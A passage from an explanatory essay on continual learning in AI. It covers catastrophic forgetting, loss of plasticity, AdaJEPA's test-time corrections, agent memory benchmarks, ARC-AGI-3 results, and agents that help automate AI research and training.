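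Testing whether the learner has to act for itself is harder. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this with kittens in 1963. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. There, one kitten walked and its harness pulled the other along in a small basket, so both saw much the same stripes move. Only the kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop.

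Nobody can raise babies like this, though researchers could pair them for a few minutes with an eye tracker, as in the experiment that would test the coupling in WOLVES. With machines, they could go further and put agent A in a simulated home where it chooses where to go and what to pick up. Agent B would start with the same weights and receive the same images in the same order, but no information about A's movements. Agent C would be a copy of B that received images chosen by a different agent that had already learned much more.

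| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A learns more than B | Knowing what you did helps you understand what you see |
| B learns more than C | Data work best when they suit what the learner doesn't yet know |
| All three learn equally well | Good data are enough, whoever chose them |

If B beat C, head-camera recordings would have a built-in disadvantage as training data. Sam's choices suited what he knew at the time, which never quite matches what a network has learned when it trains on his video.

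As of late 2026, the two sides' evidence still comes from different learners. Toddlers fail to learn verbs from an adult who doesn't respond to them, while networks learn nouns from video with nobody responding. The simulated robots in Tinker's study are one of the few cases where the same learner was trained with and without its own curiosity, and curiosity mostly made learning faster. Raviv and colleagues suggest extending their network to sight and to a body that can act and learn from the results. Video of the homes in their study already exists, but for the network to act, somebody would have to build a home where it can pick up objects such as a cup.

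## Can today's models keep learning after they are deployed?

Whether today's models keep learning after they are deployed depends on what counts as learning. A language model can use something its user mentioned a minute ago, and many AI agents (programs in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal) keep notes from one task to the next. But Dupoux and colleagues think that once developers release a model, it can no longer learn from experience the way a child who picks up a full cup too fast learns to handle the next one more carefully. In their view, larger training sets can't make up for this, because real life keeps changing and always produces cases that no training set included.

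### Where a lesson can go

Continual learning means learning new things during use without losing what one learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, covers every form of it with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n,\, s_n,\, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the model's weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ for anything the system stores outside the weights, such as notes, and $e_n$ for its latest experience. $U_n$ is the rule that turns experience into a change. A system can learn by changing its weights, its notes or both.

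Suppose a mother tells a household assistant that the lever on her daughter's toy box sticks in damp weather. That fact could go to four places:

| Place | How long the fact lasts | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | until the conversation ends or the software shortens it | everything, once the context is gone |
| Outside memory | until somebody deletes the note | whatever the agent didn't write down or can't find again |
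| The model's own weights | until later training overwrites it | possibly some older skills |
| A successor's weights | as long as people use the successor | nearly every particular, unless developers put it in the training data |

Most products rely on the context window and outside memory, and don't update the weights. A company usually runs one set of weights for all its customers, so an update from one conversation would reach everybody and might contain private details. The company would also have to test the model again after each change. It could give every customer a separate copy, but that would cost much more.

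The developmental side is right that nearly all of today's products stop learning once deployed, if learning means changing the weights. If it also includes doing better after experience, the answer depends on how much long contexts and notes help, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Why updating the weights is hard

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting, the obstacle Sutton hopes to remove, in 1989. A network with only three weights can show it. The network has one weight each for a lever, the colour red and the colour blue, and it predicts whether a toy box will light up by adding the weights of the features it detects. All three weights start at zero. The network first trains on a red box with a lever, which lights up (a target of 1), and then on a blue box with a lever, which doesn't (a target of 0).

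| Training | Lever | Red | Blue | Prediction for the red box | Prediction for the blue box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red box only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red box, then blue box | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both boxes, mixed together | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The network learned about the blue box partly by lowering the lever's weight, which its prediction for the red box also depended on. Each additional dud box in a new colour would halve that weight again, and the prediction for the red box would fall towards 0.5, although nothing about the red box had changed.

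The last row shows that one set of weights can get both boxes right. The network finds those weights if it keeps practising on the red box while it learns about the blue one, which is why replay mattered so much for the network that learned words from Coral's home. Other methods freeze the main network and add a small set of new weights for each task.

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. Many networks use units that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes a unit's weights so that its weighted input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. The training rule then computes no correction for its weights, so the unit never changes again. If a layer of 100 units lost one this way with each new task, it would have 60 working units left after 40 tasks.

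In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and their colleagues reported in *Nature* what happens over a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. A standard network got 89% right on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, makes a small change to ordinary training:

1. The program keeps a running score of how useful each unit is, $u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$, where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry it onwards, and $\eta$ is slightly below 1.
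2. Every so often it replaces a few of the units with the lowest scores.
3. A new unit gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't disturb the rest of the network.
4. The program protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

The program scores each unit by multiplying its typical output by the sum of its outgoing weights, then replaces low-scoring units. A unit with a typical output of 0.02 and outgoing weights that add up to 3 scores 0.06, while one with an output of 0.9 and weights that add up to 2 scores 1.8, so the program would replace the first. With these replacements, the networks kept their ability to learn.

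According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable rests on the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But that algorithm was designed to remedy lost plasticity rather than forgetting, and it might make forgetting worse. A unit that the network needs for red boxes will score badly during a long run of blue ones, and the program may then replace it. In a simulation based on the online game Agar.io, where conditions change constantly, continual backpropagation and two similar remedies improved little on standard reinforcement learning.

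### A world model that corrects itself as it plans

A New York University group co-led by LeCun, a co-author of the A-B-M blueprint, avoided forgetting by making every update temporary. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) started with a world model that had learned from recordings to predict the next camera image in a compressed form. A robot that plans with such a model simulates sequences of actions, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first part of it, and plans again. The model normally stays frozen throughout. This can cause trouble when, for example, an object weighs less than expected, because a frozen model repeats its mistake in every new plan (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026).

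AdaJEPA adds a correction to each round. After acting, it compares the camera image with the model's prediction and adjusts the network's last layers by one small step to reduce the error on the five latest records. Suppose the model predicts that a push will move a block 1 cm, but the block moves only 0.6 cm. If each step halves the error, the model predicts 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 cm for the next three pushes. Nobody has to supply a reward or a right answer, because the correction uses the observed result of the action.

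Wang and colleagues trained one model to push blocks shaped like a T, an L, a Z and a plus sign to a target position. The corrections nearly doubled its success rate on three shapes it had not trained on. They helped less when the researchers recoloured the block or the target red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the two apart.

AdaJEPA changes its weights during an attempt, but each new attempt starts from the same pretrained model, so the changes are lost, much as a chatbot loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. A robot that learned in the morning that a block was heavy would have to learn it again in the afternoon. The group could test whether AdaJEPA can accumulate knowledge by carrying the weights over through hundreds of attempts with different blocks and then returning to the original ones. Forgetting would probably reappear. Engineers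 also decided when the model learns, by having it update after every action.

### What agents gain from their own experience

An agent might do well on a series of tasks because it learns from them, or because it was good at them already. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each agent twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh each time. Their measure is

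$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest average possible. An agent that averages 0.40 when fresh and 0.55 with experience, where the maximum is 1, has gained $0.15/0.60 = 25\%$ of what it could have gained.

All six kinds of task contain regularities that an agent can't know in advance. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose columns have cryptic names and whose prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the designers rename the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. In another, the agent maps radio transmitters from 90 scans. Transmitters can fall silent for long stretches, and the agent has to remember that they exist, much as a baby has to remember a hidden toy.

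| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| One continuing conversation in Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which stores facts and looks them up | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
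| ACE, a playbook revised after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Agents that simply kept everything did at least as well as those with elaborate memory systems, though one comparison was nearly a tie. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order at the top is uncertain. Agents often held on to a wrong early belief even after feedback contradicted it. The best agent clearly learned on the radio and sales-forecasting tasks, but hardly at all on poker, epidemiology or software. The benchmark did not test any method that updates a model's weights, and developers have since released stronger models.

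Later results on outside memory are more positive. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds, and every form of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to the one built into the agent's software made the agent do worse in 11 of 50 cases. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, also found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, though the gains varied widely between models and fields.

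A growing store of notes causes its own interference. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists irrelevant search results, polluted records, and old lessons that do harm when the work changes. For example, an agent might write down a rule after repairing programs that mishandle boundary cases, then apply it to programs that sort things in the wrong order. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), which gives this example, argues that the agent needs to decide which tasks should use each lesson. Freezing the weights protects what the model learned in training, but it doesn't stop stored lessons from interfering with one another.

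How much memory helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of coding, research and language tasks in which agents could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compared them with ordinary series that didn't guarantee this. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new things on the series with reusable parts. On the ordinary series, the designs were hard to tell apart, gains were often limited, and memory sometimes made agents worse. An average gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the tasks had in common.

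The *Continual Learning Exam* more closely resembles a job. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments that build on one another. One task includes deciding which fixes a company's chip design needs, adapting them, and then warning customers about chips already sold. The agents could keep notes, but their weights stayed frozen. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it got a second try after feedback. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 286 of the 600 assignments (47.67%) and completed all five assignments in 28 tasks.

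The model passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the assignments it reached at the five successive levels, so its pass rate didn't steadily improve. This isn't good evidence that it failed to learn, since later assignments have more requirements and it reached them only on ladders where it had already done well. The exam's designers point out that measuring the value of the notes would take a matched run that wipes them before each task.

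### Learning an unfamiliar game

Games that nobody has played before allow a more direct comparison with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the median among people who completed the same level. About 500 members of the public set this baseline. Together they could solve every game, but many individuals couldn't. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of 12 people finished one game, while 9 of 13 finished another.

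When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. Soon afterwards GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Later in the year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores for two ways of carrying information from one move to the next:

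| Reasoning effort | Only the notes that the model chose to write | Hidden reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights and the games were the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the software preserved. A model that has to summarise its own discoveries loses much of their value, even within a single game. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact rules for how each game worked and lists of planned moves.

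A model with frozen weights can therefore explore an unfamiliar world, work out its rules and use them, in fewer moves than a typical person. This is much of what Gopnik asked for, at least inside a game. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, while the real world is messier and more open-ended. Kalaitzidis's objection also applies, since Astra may be quick at these games because it trained on similar ones, though the people had also played other games for years. Scores for separate games don't show whether a model would improve over many games.

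Most of the improvement since March probably came from training new models. Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes, while models from the spring scored below 1%.

### Agents that help to train the next model

Defenders of scaling can reply that replacing a model with a better one is also a way of learning, and that people do less and less of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

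The 79% is the most relevant figure here because Dupoux and colleagues want the machine to take over the engineers' job, which includes watching a training run and noticing when it goes wrong. At OpenAI, software now does a good share of that monitoring.

People still do much of the rest, and OpenAI describes them as still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen. Longer projects also give errors more chances to add up. If a project had five tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time ($0.46^5 \approx 0.02$). With an 80% chance for each task, the figure would be about 33%, so this limit may not last if the agents improve. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and had called for a voluntary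 slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these agents get better at research by doing it. The researchers gave five agents series of small machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, and another started afresh on each one. The researchers measured efficiency by averaging the score of the best solution so far over the whole 30 minutes. A run that finds a solution scoring 0.8 after 6 minutes gets $0.8 \times 24/30 = 0.64$, and one that finds it after 15 minutes gets 0.40, although both end with the same score.

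On this measure, experience helped all five agents, by between 3.0 points out of 100 (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 (Kimi K3). The experienced copies were 24 points ahead on average after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points ahead at the deadline, when two of the five still led. Memory mostly sped up the agents' progress, as curiosity did for Tinker's robots. Four of the agents had only one pair of runs each, so small differences mean little. A small problem with a 30-minute limit may also leave less to discover than real research does, and an agent with a week to work could benefit more from what it learned the month before.

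### Who decides what to learn?

If agents took over all of this work, they would notice that a model repeats itself, collect examples, start a training run, check the result and release a successor. The system as a whole would then learn from its failures without an engineer. The deciding would happen outside the network, but that is no objection, because the A-B-M blueprint also places its controller outside the parts that learn.

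But a system whose agents train their successors would resemble evolution more than childhood, because it would automate something close to the blueprint's outer loop, which designs the next newborn. Learning within a lifetime would still depend on context windows and notes, because a successor might learn from millions of conversations that levers stick in damp weather, but not that the lever in this kitchen does. A strong successor with good notes may be enough for many purposes, but it will fall short when the lesson is a skill that is hard to write down, such as how much force a worn lever needs.

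A stricter requirement is that the learner choose what to learn. The *Continual Learning Exam* ranks systems by how much they decide for themselves. At the lowest level, human-written rules determine what the system learns from and when. At higher levels, the system makes those decisions as it works, then adapts them to unfamiliar fields, and then designs its own investigations of a given problem. At the highest level, it also chooses which problems to pursue. The exam places today's agents, such as Codex, at the lowest level, though the way they choose what to write down shows signs of the next.

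OpenAI's figures measure success on tasks that researchers gave the agents. Even if the agents succeeded every time, the researchers would still be deciding what was worth learning, and Oudeyer's complaint was about that choice. In the alchemy game, GPT-5 made one easy potion over and over, which is a reason not to assume that skill automatically brings the ability to choose well. A direct test would give an agent a computing budget and control over its own training, but no list of its weaknesses. A copy with the same budget would train on data that engineers chose, and both would then be tested on skills that nobody had named in advance.
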